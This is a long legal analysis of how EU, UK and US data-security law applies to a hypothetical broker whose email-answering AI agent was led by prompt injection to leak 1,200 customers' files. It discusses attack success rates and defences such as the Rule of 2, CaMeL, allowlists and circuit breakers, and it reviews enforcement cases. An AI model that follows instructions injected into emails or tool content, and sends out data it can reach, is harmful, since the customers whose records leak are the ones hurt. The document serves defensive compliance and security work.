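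Article 5(1)(f) contains the general principle that controllers must keep personal data secure, and Article 5(2) requires them to be able to demonstrate that they do. Article 32 has the fuller test, which both the broker and its vendor must meet. Each must adopt technical and organisational measures that make the data as secure as the risk calls for. Four factors determine what is appropriate:

- the state of the art
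- the costs of implementation
- the kind and extent of the processing, its context and its purposes
- how likely and how severe the risk to people's rights and freedoms is

The UK's version, *Article 32 Security of processing*, lists the same factors. The ICO's *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI powered cyber threats* (2026) applies this duty to attacks that use AI and does not propose a new standard.

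Article 25 repeats these factors but applies earlier. A controller must build in data protection when it chooses the means of processing, and by default it may process only the data that each purpose needs. According to the AEPD, the controller must consider these factors when it selects and configures an agent. A broker that connected its agent to all 40,000 files because that was the default setting would have an Article 25 problem from the first day. Its vendor would not, since Article 25 binds only controllers.

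### Applying the factors to an agent

Severity is the easiest factor to assess, because the broker's files contain health notes and a single leak could affect 40,000 people. Likelihood is much harder to assess. In the evaluation that Willison cited, none of 720 attempts succeeded. Even if every attempt had been an independent random trial, that result would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, 200 hostile emails would have a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the broker could not treat 0.4% as an upper limit.

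The GDPR does not define "state of the art". It is usually understood to mean effective measures that are actually available, so neither untested research ideas nor common industry practice sets the standard. The standard also changes over time, and Article 24 requires controllers to review and update their measures where necessary. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review published in September, found that existing defences only partly reduce the risk of prompt injection. The studies of these defences used different agents, attacks and definitions of success, so a deployer cannot easily show that its chosen defence is the best available.

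It is uncertain whether "costs of implementation" include lost usefulness. Blocking the agent from health notes would cost the broker almost nothing to set up, but its staff would have to answer some emails themselves. An Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, took a broad view in an opinion before the Court's leading judgment on security. According to SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties*, the Advocate General would balance people's interests against the controller's economic interests and technological capacity. The Court kept to the factors listed in the GDPR.

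### What a breach proves

That judgment arose from a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency. In July 2019 the media revealed that attackers had published data from its systems, affecting more than six million people. One of them sued for 1,000 leva, about €510. A lower court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency failed to adopt security measures.

The CJEU's *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) was the first judgment specifically on the GDPR's security requirements, according to *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024). The Court held that a leak to outsiders does not by itself prove that a controller's measures were inadequate. The GDPR requires controllers to manage the risk of breaches, not to eliminate it. The Court also reasoned that letting controllers show that their measures were appropriate would make no sense if they had to prevent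 every breach.

But the Court put the burden of proof on the controller, so the Bulgarian claimant did not have to show what the agency had done wrong. It reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove that a controller's security was inadequate. Although the ruling concerned compensation claims, the Court derived the burden from a "rule of general application" in Articles 5, 24 and 32, so the broker should expect the DPC to start from the same position.

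Under the Court's two-stage assessment, a national court first identifies the risks of a breach and their likelihood and severity, then decides whether the measures were appropriate to those risks. The controller has some discretion, but the national court must examine what the measures were, how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice. A policy requiring staff to supervise the agent would do little to show that the measures were appropriate if nobody had time to follow it.

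Courts need not always order an expert's report. The CJEU accepted that a recent review by an independent public authority might make one unnecessary. An expert's report also cannot settle the matter automatically. A consultant's favourable report on the broker's agent would be useful evidence, but a judge would still have to look at the agent's actual permissions.

The CJEU's *BL v MediaMarktSaturn Hagen-Iserlohn GmbH* (2024) applied the same approach to a mistake by staff. A man bought a household appliance on credit at a German electronics shop. At the collection counter, another customer jumped the queue, and employees gave that customer the appliance and the buyer's paperwork, which included his income and bank details. The Court held that such a mistake can indicate that the shop's security measures were inadequate, for instance if its organisation ignored the risks, but is not enough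 on its own to prove it. A court must also consider the controller's evidence.

An outsider attacked the broker, as in the Bulgarian case, but did so by getting the broker's own system to hand over the files, which is closer to what happened at the collection counter. Under either case, the leak alone does not prove that the broker's security was inadequate, but the broker has to produce evidence that it was appropriate. Useful evidence would include a risk assessment from before the launch that considered prompt injection, the reasons for each permission the agent had, and test results. A broker that had never written any of this down would have difficulty even if its measures were sensible.

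(Courts in the UK are not bound by these two judgments, which came after Brexit, but they may take them into account.)

### Why prompt injection is awkward for this test

The tax agency could at least argue about which measures would have kept the hackers out, but David C warns that there may be no measure that stops every prompt injection attack.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in a broad class of models, those that represent instructions and outside text in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. These models cannot reliably identify where a piece of text came from, and outside text enters the computation that controls what they do. Training is also finite, so it cannot cover the unlimited number of ways to express the same instruction. The paper compares the problem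 to buffer overflows, a software flaw that took programmers decades of layered defences to contain.

That result measures how easily a model can be manipulated, but data protection law is about what happens to the data. An agent could have an easily manipulated model and still be unable to leak much. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes this idea precise for "plan-then-execute" agents, which broadly decide on their steps before they read outside content. It compares such an agent with a reference agent that an attacker can influence only through the task itself. The real agent counts as secure if an injection never lets the attacker tell apart two possible values of the user's data that the attacker could not already tell apart with the reference agent.

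Suppose the task is to send a customer the date of their next appointment. The recipient learns the date anyway, so an injection that reveals only the date reveals nothing extra. An agent that lets an injection reveal a diagnosis fails the definition. A proof that an agent meets this definition would be much stronger evidence than a benchmark because, as the paper points out, benchmarks cannot show that no attack succeeds. But the proof would not make the task itself safe, since if the broker had told its agent to send claim files to anyone who asked, the reference agent would leak them too.

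The broker's agent has no such guarantee, since it chooses its next step after reading each email. Whatever filters the broker buys, some risk remains that a stranger's email will make the agent leak health notes. Article 32 either lets the broker accept that risk once it has taken good precautions, or forbids giving such an agent those files at all.

### The case for accepting the risk

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, which implies that some remaining risk is acceptable. The CJEU also noted that the GDPR's preamble refers to measures to "mitigate" risks. If any remaining chance of a leak made processing unlawful, companies could not use email for personal data either.

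Human staff are perhaps the best comparison. Criminals regularly trick employees into sending out customer files, and no amount of training has stopped this completely. Insurance brokers can still give their staff access to customer files, but they must train people, limit what each can open and notice when something goes wrong. It would be odd for the law to hold software to a standard of perfection that it has never applied to employees.

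The AEPD also gives this reading some support. It tells organisations to "accept the possibility of failure" and to design their processing so that errors do limited damage. It says that as systems become more complex, organisations have to assume that failures will occur. It adds that both irrational rejection and uncritical acceptance of AI agents can be harmful.

The comparison with staff is imperfect, though, because an employee who falls for a trick usually makes one mistake, and colleagues may then hear about it. An email that fools one copy of an agent may work at every company that uses the same product, at any hour and within minutes. A failure rate that is tolerable in one claims handler could be too high in software that handles the whole mailbox.

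### The case for forbidding the combination

The other reading starts from the fact that the broker chose this risk by connecting a language model to strangers' emails, 40,000 customer files and an outbound channel at once. The CJEU wrote that controllers must adopt measures intended to avoid breaches "in so far as it is at all possible". The broker could have left out one of the three connections, which would have prevented the leak.

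On this view, Article 25 matters more than Article 32. When the broker designed the system, it should have asked whether the agent needed health notes, and adding a filter later, even a good one, could not excuse a bad design.

Regulators have come close to this position. The AEPD endorses the "Rule of 2", under which an unsupervised agent should combine at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the power to act. It gives the example of an agent that answers incoming email automatically and has unrestricted access to sensitive information, a configuration it says "should not be allowed". The broker had almost exactly this setup. According to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026), the Dutch regulator called on companies and users in February 2026 to keep sensitive systems free of agents such as OpenClaw,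 an open-source tool with access to emails, files and accounts. David C, writing as a security specialist, says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

None of these statements is a binding interpretation of Article 32. The AEPD calls the Rule of 2 a general minimum focused on cybersecurity and a good starting point for analysis. A deployer could therefore argue that a particular case warrants a different conclusion.

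### Risk that the deployer could have avoided

The two readings partly overlap. Even the Rule of 2 allows the broker's agent to read both outside mail and customer files if a person approves what it sends. The argument for accepting risk covers only the risk that remains after appropriate measures, which can include removing access the agent does not need.

The GDPR is probably best read as tolerating the risk that remains once the deployer has removed what it reasonably could. The broker could reasonably have removed most of its risk. An agent that answers questions about renewal dates does not need notes about back operations, and it never needs 1,200 people's files to answer one email. The broker would therefore have a weak case. Proving that prompt injection is unsolvable would not help much, because that would, if anything, be a reason to have limited the agent's access.

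The difficult case is an agent that really does need everything, such as one that answers patients' urgent messages out of hours, when waiting for a person to approve each reply could cause harm. The GDPR sets a procedure for such cases instead of a fixed answer. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk, such as large-scale use of health data. If the assessment finds a high risk that the controller cannot sufficiently reduce, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before starting. The regulator normally has eight weeks to respond, can take six more in complex cases, and can prohibit the processing.

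The AEPD says that whether using an agent requires an impact assessment depends on the processing and the type of agent. The broker very likely needed one, given its 40,000 files with health notes. If it skipped the assessment, it would have infringed Article 35 and would lack the document that could best support its defence under Article 32.

### Reasonable security in the United States

The main federal standard comes from section 5 of the FTC Act, a consumer protection law that prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices. Orrick's *Third Circuit to Wyndham* (2015) sets out the three-part test for unfairness. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers must not reasonably be able to avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it.

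The case against the hotel group Wyndham established that this test can cover poor data security. Hackers broke into the company's systems three times by similar methods and took data on hundreds of thousands of people, which led to $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, according to Justia's *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015). Wyndham objected that the FTC had never told companies which security practices the law required. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that the company was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could fail the statute's cost-benefit test, not to "ascertainable certainty" about the required practices.

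National Law Review's *Commission Win Appeals Court Agrees FTC Can Regulate Business Data Security* reports that the court's version of that test weighs the probability and expected size of the harm at a given level of security against the costs of better security. Suppose an American mortgage broker could stop its agent from opening full loan files, which would lower the yearly chance of leaking 40,000 of them from 3% to 1%. If each leaked file causes $100 of harm, a leak costs customers $4 million, and the restriction saves them an expected $80,000 a year. If the restriction cost less than that, leaving the agent unrestricted would be hard to justify. These numbers are invented, and for a real agent nobody would know the two probabilities with much confidence.

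Few customers would know that an agent reads their files, so they could hardly avoid the injury. But the FTC would have to prove its case, while a European controller has to prove that its security was appropriate. A lack of evidence about an agent could therefore help an American company but hurt a European one.

The Wyndham ruling is more worrying for a company that takes no precautions than for one whose precautions fail. According to JD Supra, the court noted that the FTC had alleged missing practices rather than weak ones, and that the legal risk "should have been painfully clear" after the second hack. A deployer that kept running an unchanged agent after a first leak would be in a similar position to Wyndham. The court also thought companies could learn what the law expects from the FTC's published guide and earlier complaints, although neither is a formal rule. But it was ruling on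 an early appeal, so it never decided whether Wyndham's security was unfair.

Three years later, a different appeals court limited what the FTC can demand after it finds a violation. LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, had exposed a file on about 9,300 patients through a file-sharing program on an office computer, and the FTC ordered it to create a reasonable data security programme. The court set that order aside in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, in an opinion by Judge Tjoflat (2018). It assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice. It objected that the order did not require the company to stop any specific unfair act, as Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) explains. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals Vacates Cease and Desist Order as Unenforceable* quotes the court's complaint that LabMD would have had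 to meet an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

A company can be liable under a vague standard, but the FTC needs to be precise when it orders that company to change. An order to "secure AI agents reasonably" would be open to challenge under the LabMD ruling. An order requiring human approval before an agent that reads outside email can open customer files would be much easier to defend in court. The FTC could therefore end up imposing something like the Rule of 2 on individual companies, even though no American statute contains it.

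### Rules for American financial businesses

Financial businesses have more detailed duties. The FTC's Safeguards Rule, which also contains the reporting duty for lenders, requires a written security programme based on a risk assessment. Businesses must limit each authorised user to the customer information that user needs, monitor and log what those users do, and check that their service providers maintain appropriate safeguards. Unless they monitor their systems continuously, they must also commission a penetration test (a simulated attack) every year and scan for known weaknesses every six months. Businesses with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of these duties, including the testing.

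The rule does not mention prompt injection, but several of these duties apply naturally to agents. A mortgage broker that gives an agent access to every loan file would struggle to claim that it limited access to what was needed. The rule seems to be written for people, so an agent may not count as an "authorised user", but the employee whose login the agent uses certainly does.

New York's Department of Financial Services has a similar regulation, Part 500, for the banks, insurers, insurance brokers and other businesses it licenses. It requires risk assessments, limited access privileges, yearly penetration tests and checks on outside suppliers, with exemptions for small businesses. In October 2024 the department issued guidance explaining how Part 500 already covers the risks of AI, without adding new requirements. Part 500 would apply to the Irish broker only if it held a New York licence.

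Each year, a business under Part 500 must either certify that it materially complied with the regulation or acknowledge that it did not and describe the shortcomings. Its highest-ranking executive and its head of information security must both sign. If the business's agent can open every customer's file, they must decide whether they can truthfully certify that access was limited to what the job required, even if nothing leaked that year.

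## Which defences against prompt injection count as appropriate?

The AEPD's February 2026 guidance lists dozens of security measures for AI agents. It does not bind the DPC, but a regulator could use it as evidence of what a deployer should have known and done.

### What the authorities recommend

The Rule of 2, which the AEPD recommends as a minimum, began in 2021 as a guideline for web browsers, and Meta was among those who later adapted it to AI agents. It leaves the broker three ways to run its agent:

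- The agent reads outside mail and customer files, and a person supervises every action that has an effect inside or outside the company.
- The agent opens customer files and acts alone, but reads only material that the broker knows to be safe, such as its own internal forms.
- The agent reads outside mail and acts alone, but cannot reach sensitive information or personal data.

The third option is impossible if taken literally, because customers' emails contain personal data. The AEPD presumably means data the organisation already holds.

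The AEPD also calls the rule a starting point for analysis. In context, this seems to mean that an agent which satisfies the rule may need further safeguards, for instance against using inaccurate data, so a deployer that broke the rule would gain little by citing the phrase.

The AEPD also wants organisations to choose measures based on evidence that they work, and calls piling up measures without such analysis "security theatre". For example, if a broker bought three filters that all missed the same hostile email, the second and third would have added no protection against it.

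In the article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare after a decade of data leaks had led to better defaults. A company that loses data to SQL injection today has little excuse, but a regulator assessing a leak caused by prompt injection has to judge a combination of partial measures.

David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can make the model do anything its tools allow, and to restrict those tools with "deterministic" safeguards, meaning ordinary software whose behaviour doesn't depend on a language model. He considers this more important than trying to keep hostile text away from the model.

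Since the ICO has no separate standard for AI, a British deployer would probably look to the NCSC for technical detail. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST, helped develop a test of resistance to indirect prompt injection with Anthropic, the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. NIST doesn't regulate companies, but the FTC or a court could still use such a test to judge a company's defences.

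### Training the model

Model providers train their models to ignore injected instructions. OpenAI has partly automated this with GPT-Red, a model that attacks the company's other models, observes their responses and tries again. OpenAI uses the attacks in training. The Hacker News (2026) reports that, on a test of direct injection, GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5, which came out four months earlier.

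However, the broker needs protection from indirect injection, where the attack arrives through tools or outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 than attacks typed into the chat. A figure for direct attacks would therefore be the wrong evidence for a deployer to cite in defence of its email agent.

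Training a model to resist prompt injection requires no work from the deployer, but the deployer can't inspect the result, and the vendor may replace the model at any time. The AEPD therefore advises organisations to control when updates go live and to be able to return to an earlier version.

### Filtering and marking outside text

A filter blocks incoming text that looks like an attack. Microsoft uses one called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Microsoft also uses "spotlighting", which marks outside text as data.

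David C accepts that marking makes attacks harder. He is wary of filters that search for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Such filters can also hold up genuine mail, such as a customer's request to "please ignore my previous email and cancel the claim".

Safeguards around a model can still make a large difference. In May 2026, Anthropic tested a browser agent running its Opus 4.8 model. Attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without the company's safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. With the safeguards on and the model's extended reasoning off, no attack succeeded. A failure rate therefore describes a model in a particular configuration, so a vendor that builds its own agent on Opus 4.8 can't assume that the 0.5% rate applies to that agent.

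The AEPD wants checks at every stage of the agent's work and labels that record where each piece of text came from. Checking only incoming mail isn't enough, because an agent may store hostile text in its memory and act on it later.

### Measured failure rates

The test that NIST's centre helped develop has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of a screen. According to TechFeed, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on the company's own tests from September, calls them its most robust models to that date on the 28-scenario test.

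Results for older models show how quickly the rates have fallen and how much they depend on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan test, where attackers had up to 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports results for up to 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 while it controlled a screen.

If every attempt had the same chance of success, p, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column below applies that formula to the rate for a single attempt:

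| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, same test | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, test with 28 scenarios | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, same test | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

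The measured figures are all lower than the formula predicts, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. An attacker who has failed 50 times against a resistant agent will probably fail on the next attempt too. The formula therefore overstates the danger from one persistent attacker. The danger still grows with more attempts, and for Opus 5 it was ten times as high with 15 attempts as with one.

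Suppose that 20 attackers a year each make 15 attempts on the broker's agent, and that each attacker has a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once in those 15 attempts. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one attacker succeeds in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many attackers a small broker faces.

An attacker can target many companies at once, so even a low failure rate can expose many people. If someone sends one hostile email to each of 1,000 companies whose agents fail 0.2% of the time, the attack will succeed against two of them on average, whether or not the results are independent. If each company has 40,000 customers, the attacker could reach the files of 80,000 people.

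A deployer should also check whether a published test resembles its own use. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but when the model controlled a screen, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on. OpenAI's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks through connected services and gave a robustness score instead of an attack success rate, so a buyer can't easily compare it with Anthropic's figures. The broker would learn more by testing its own agent on a mailbox of invented customer emails.

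### Limiting outbound traffic

A manipulated agent can't send data through a channel it doesn't have. OpenAI applies this idea in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. With the setting on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network.

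Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT less useful. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting disables Deep Research and agent mode, search results may be out of date, and ChatGPT can't fetch images from the web or download files for analysis. OpenAI also says that hostile text can still reach the model and distort its answers, and it does not guarantee that data can't leak. Even so, Willison (2026) wrote that the setting "looks really good to me".

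In accounts that an organisation manages, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so an administrator has to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises against letting untrusted apps take any action, and against letting trusted apps write anything that an attacker could see.

OpenAI has broadened its description of who needs the setting. In February it described a small group, such as executives and security teams, and said most users didn't need it. The help page now describes people and organisations that handle sensitive data and want stricter protection, which would include a business with thousands of health notes. OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features that use the network, so a deployer that switched one on could hardly claim it hadn't been warned.

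Lockdown Mode wouldn't suit the broker, whose agent has to send replies. The broker could instead use a list of approved outside services, which the AEPD recommends, with a narrower list for each task. In the AEPD's example, an agent that answers questions about regulations doesn't need the web if the organisation keeps an up-to-date collection of them. The broker's agent needs the customer files, the mail server and perhaps a few insurers' systems. Such a list would have blocked the requests to the attacker's address, and its main drawback is the work of keeping it current. The vendor would have to enforce the list because the agent runs on its servers, so the broker should check before buying that the vendor can do this.

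Even with an approved list, the agent must be able to answer emails from new addresses, so an attacker could still ask it to put someone else's file in the reply.

### Human approval

A person who checks each reply might notice if one contains someone else's file. The AEPD recommends approval before high-impact or irreversible actions, and it counts sending a message as irreversible. It also suggests approval when an agent does something unusual, such as opening a database outside its normal work.

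Read strictly, this would require approval for every email the broker's agent sends. If the agent writes 300 replies a day and each check takes a minute, reviewing them takes five hours, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. The reviewer may also start approving everything without reading it. The AEPD warns about this tendency, called automation bias, and says reviewers need authority, training, independence and enough time for each decision. A regulator could ask the broker how long its reviewers spent on each message and how often they rejected one.

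A less burdensome arrangement would require approval only for bulk transfers and for messages that send customer data to an address not on that customer's record. The AEPD suggests something similar for mass transfers and communications to third parties. But approval has to cover every channel through which data can leave. In the EchoLeak attack, the data left in a web request made by the employee's own software, so a person approving outgoing emails would not have seen it.

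### Designs that keep untrusted text away from tools

Some designs accept that outside text will sometimes mislead the model, and prevent that text from choosing the agent's actions. David C cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications of this kind. Their system, CaMeL, works as follows:

1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps.
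2. A second model reads the outside text. It has no tools and can only return pieces of information, such as a date or a name.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks whether its rules allow that information to go to that recipient.

An email with hidden instructions might make the second model return the wrong date, but it can't add a step that sends customer files to a stranger. CaMeL does lose some usefulness, completing 77% of tasks with its security guarantees on AgentDojo, a common test for agents, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Microsoft's related approach, FIDES, controls how information may flow through an agent, and PYMNTS says it prevents indirect prompt injection deterministically.

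CaMeL relies on a trusted user who makes a request. The broker's agent has no such user, because each task arrives in an email from outside. The broker could instead set the steps in advance, as the AEPD suggests administrators do where appropriate. Ordinary software would match the sender's address to a customer and give the model only that customer's policy record, without health notes. The model would draft an answer, and the software would send it only to the address on the customer's record.

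This follows the principle, which David C takes from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An attacker who forged a customer's address would gain nothing, because the reply would go to the real customer. The broker's staff would have to handle anything that doesn't fit the fixed steps, such as a widow writing from her own address about her late husband's policy.

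### Logs and automatic cut-offs

The AEPD wants deployers to keep logs despite the risk that they will mix data from many tasks. It proposes that the model component record only the origin and type of each request, while the deployer keeps the content in a separate log for each task and sets a time limit for deleting it. The model provider would then not keep customers' health notes, and the broker could have read what data left on day 19.

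Logs can also help to stop an attack in progress. David C points out that attackers will probably need several attempts to refine their method, so failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack. The AEPD recommends "circuit breakers", which automatically stop an agent when it does something abnormal, such as opening many files. The broker's agent opened 1,200 customers' files within minutes. A limit of five customers per email would have stopped it at the sixth, and hardly any genuine email would need more than five.

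### What a regulator could now expect

A regulator could reasonably expect measures that are available, fairly cheap and effective even when the model fails. For a business that holds health notes on thousands of people, several now meet that description:

| Measure | Effect on the broker's leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list of outside addresses | Blocks the requests | Keeping the list current |
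| Access only to the sender's own record, without health notes | At most one customer's policy record leaks | Staff answer more emails |
| Limit on customers per email | The agent stops after five | Occasional false alarms |
| Approval for bulk or unusual transfers | Probably stops the leak | Some staff time |
| Content log under the broker's control | Shows what left, but doesn't prevent the leak | Another store of data to protect |
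| Current model with the vendor's safeguards on | Makes the leak less likely | Perhaps a higher price |

The broker would not need all of these measures. If its agent could open only the sender's own record, a limit on the number of customers would add little. The AEPD's objection to piling up measures would support a deployer that chose two or three good ones and could explain why they were enough. The broker's case is weak partly because it had neither an approved list nor a limit on what its agent could open.

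The date of the leak also matters. The NCSC published David C's article in December 2025, and the AEPD published its guidance two months later. A deployer whose agent leaked data in 2024 could say with some justification that authorities had not yet given such specific advice, but that excuse would be weak for a leak today.

### What deployers can still dispute

The most important open question is whether a deployer can justify the combination that the Rule of 2 forbids by using a very resistant model. When the AEPD issued its guidance, the newest published results included the 57.1% for Opus 4.6 with safeguards on. Opus 5's results are far better, so a deployer could argue that the rule reflects weaker models. The agent would also compare well with human staff if employees fall for tricks more than 0.2% of the time.

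This argument has some force for an agent whose mistakes would do limited harm. It is much weaker for the broker, because one successful injection could expose 40,000 people's data and a small change to the agent's access would have prevented that. Lowering the failure rate also doesn't remove the need to limit access, since a deployer can do both.

Regulators also can't yet expect every deployer to use a design like CaMeL. A small broker depends on what vendors sell and could hardly build such a system itself. A large insurer that develops its own agents would find it harder to justify not having considered one. It is also debatable whether a person must approve every reply, particularly where the agent can access only the data of the customer it is answering.

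### What fails alone

Telling the model to ignore commands in emails is not enough, because the model processes the attacker's text along with that instruction and may follow the attacker's text instead. A list of forbidden phrases is even weaker. Training and filters are worth having, but a deployer that relied on them alone would accept that an occasional successful attack could reach every file and outbound channel the model can access.

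A reviewer who approves hundreds of messages an hour wouldn't help much either. The broker might also produce a brochure in which a vendor promises that its filter "stops" prompt injection. David C specifically warns buyers about such claims, so the brochure could become evidence that the broker hadn't looked into the risk.

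## How have regulators judged earlier failures of automated systems?

Regulators' decisions are better evidence of what they punish than guidance such as the AEPD's. Regulators in the UK, Ireland, Italy and South Korea have ruled on leaks in which a company's software exposed personal data and no employee chose to send it. None of that software was an AI agent, but one of the companies, Ticketmaster, made nearly every argument that the broker might be tempted to make.

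### A chatbot on Ticketmaster's payment page

Ticketmaster, an online ticket seller, bought a chatbot from Inbenta to match customers' questions to help articles. Each customer's browser loaded the chatbot's code from Inbenta's servers. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020), Ticketmaster chose to put the chatbot on several pages, including the one where customers entered their card details. In February 2018 an attacker altered the code on Inbenta's servers. The chatbot then copied what customers entered, including card numbers and security codes, and sent it to the attacker.

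Ticketmaster received several warnings. In April about 50 customers of the bank Monzo reported fraud, and Monzo soon gave Ticketmaster what it called "smoking gun" proof. One customer had mistyped a card's expiry date on Ticketmaster's site, so the purchase failed, and a fraudster later tried the card with the same wrong date. Other banks and card companies also raised suspicions. In May a Twitter user pointed out that an extra line in the chatbot's code sent information to an outside website. Ticketmaster had replied to an earlier tweet from the same user that this was "not a virus".

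Ticketmaster hired four forensics firms, but it first had them examine its Australian business and Windows systems, where they wouldn't have found an altered script. In June they scanned 117 terabytes of data and found nothing. On 23 June Ticketmaster ran a card payment through its own page, watched the network traffic, and found the malicious code that day. The ICO counted about nine weeks between Monzo's warning and this fairly simple test. Ticketmaster notified 9.4 million customers in Europe that the attack might have affected them.

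Ticketmaster argued that the attack was new, that Inbenta had promised by contract to keep its software free of malware, and that Inbenta had falsely reassured it. The ICO rejected these arguments. It listed earlier publications that described the risk, including a 2014 blog post about outside scripts on banks' websites and a 2015 answer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It gave little weight to Inbenta's security certificates and didn't accept that a contract protected customers as well as technical measures would have.

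One such measure was subresource integrity, in which the browser compares a script with a fingerprint of the approved version and refuses to run it if they differ. Ticketmaster said this was unworkable because it would have to update the fingerprint whenever Inbenta changed the code, but it didn't know how often Inbenta did so. The ICO also pointed out that Ticketmaster could have left the chatbot off the payment page, since it wasn't needed to take payments.

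The ICO found that Ticketmaster had infringed Articles 5(1)(f) and 32 of the GDPR. It fined the company £1.25 million, down from a proposed £1.5 million because of the pandemic's effect on the business. The fine covered only the four weeks after the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. The ICO also dropped a provisional finding that Ticketmaster had notified it late, after the company argued that the ICO had used the wrong test for awareness.

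Ticketmaster appealed the fine, and the tribunal put the appeal on hold while customers sued the company, according to Hunton's *Ticketmaster appeal of ICO fine stayed by UK tribunal until 2023*. Ticketmaster settled with those customers and then with its supplier, according to Clark (2022) in *Ticketmaster settles with contractor Inbenta in UK data-breach case*. It then withdrew the appeal and paid the fine, according to DecisionMarketing's *Ticketmaster drops GDPR appeal and pays £1.25m fine*, so no tribunal ruled on the ICO's reasoning.

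### SQL injection at TalkTalk

The October 2015 attack on the telecoms company TalkTalk is the closest technical comparison. The attacker used SQL injection, which, like prompt injection, makes a system treat an outsider's text as commands. Inside Privacy's *Inherited infrastructure, outdated software and other failings* notes that TalkTalk had inherited the three webpages attacked through an earlier acquisition. The attacker reached the names, addresses, dates of birth and contact details of 156,959 customers.

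The ICO had an easy case against TalkTalk. It described SQL injection as an attack that people had understood for more than ten years and could defend against. TalkTalk's database software was also out of date and had a bug that let the attacker bypass access restrictions. A fix had been available for more than three and a half years. TalkTalk did nothing about two earlier SQL injection attacks, in July and September 2015, because it wasn't monitoring the pages.

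The ICO fined TalkTalk £400,000. The law before the GDPR capped fines at £500,000, so the sum looks small next to later fines. SecurityWeek reports that TalkTalk could reduce it to £320,000 by paying early. The company put the cost of the attack at around £42 million, according to IBTimes UK. The ICO separately fined TalkTalk £1,000 for reporting a breach late, and a tribunal dismissed the company's appeal in August 2016, according to Hunton.

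### Two design faults at Facebook

In April 2021 journalists reported that someone had put Facebook users' data online. It covered about 530 million people, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland DPA fines Meta €265 million*. The data had been scraped, meaning that automated tools had collected it in bulk from the site's ordinary features. The Irish Data Protection Commission examined Facebook's search and the contact importers on Messenger and Instagram, according to its *Data Protection Commission announces decision in Facebook “Data Scraping” Inquiry* (2022). A contact importer lets people find their friends by uploading phone numbers, so anyone who uploads enough numbers can also find out whose they are.

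The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €265 million and ordered it to make changes. The DPC found that Meta had infringed Articles 25(1) and 25(2), the duties to build in data protection and to limit processing by default. The other EU regulators all agreed with the decision, according to the DPC's *Inquiry concerning Meta Dataset*.

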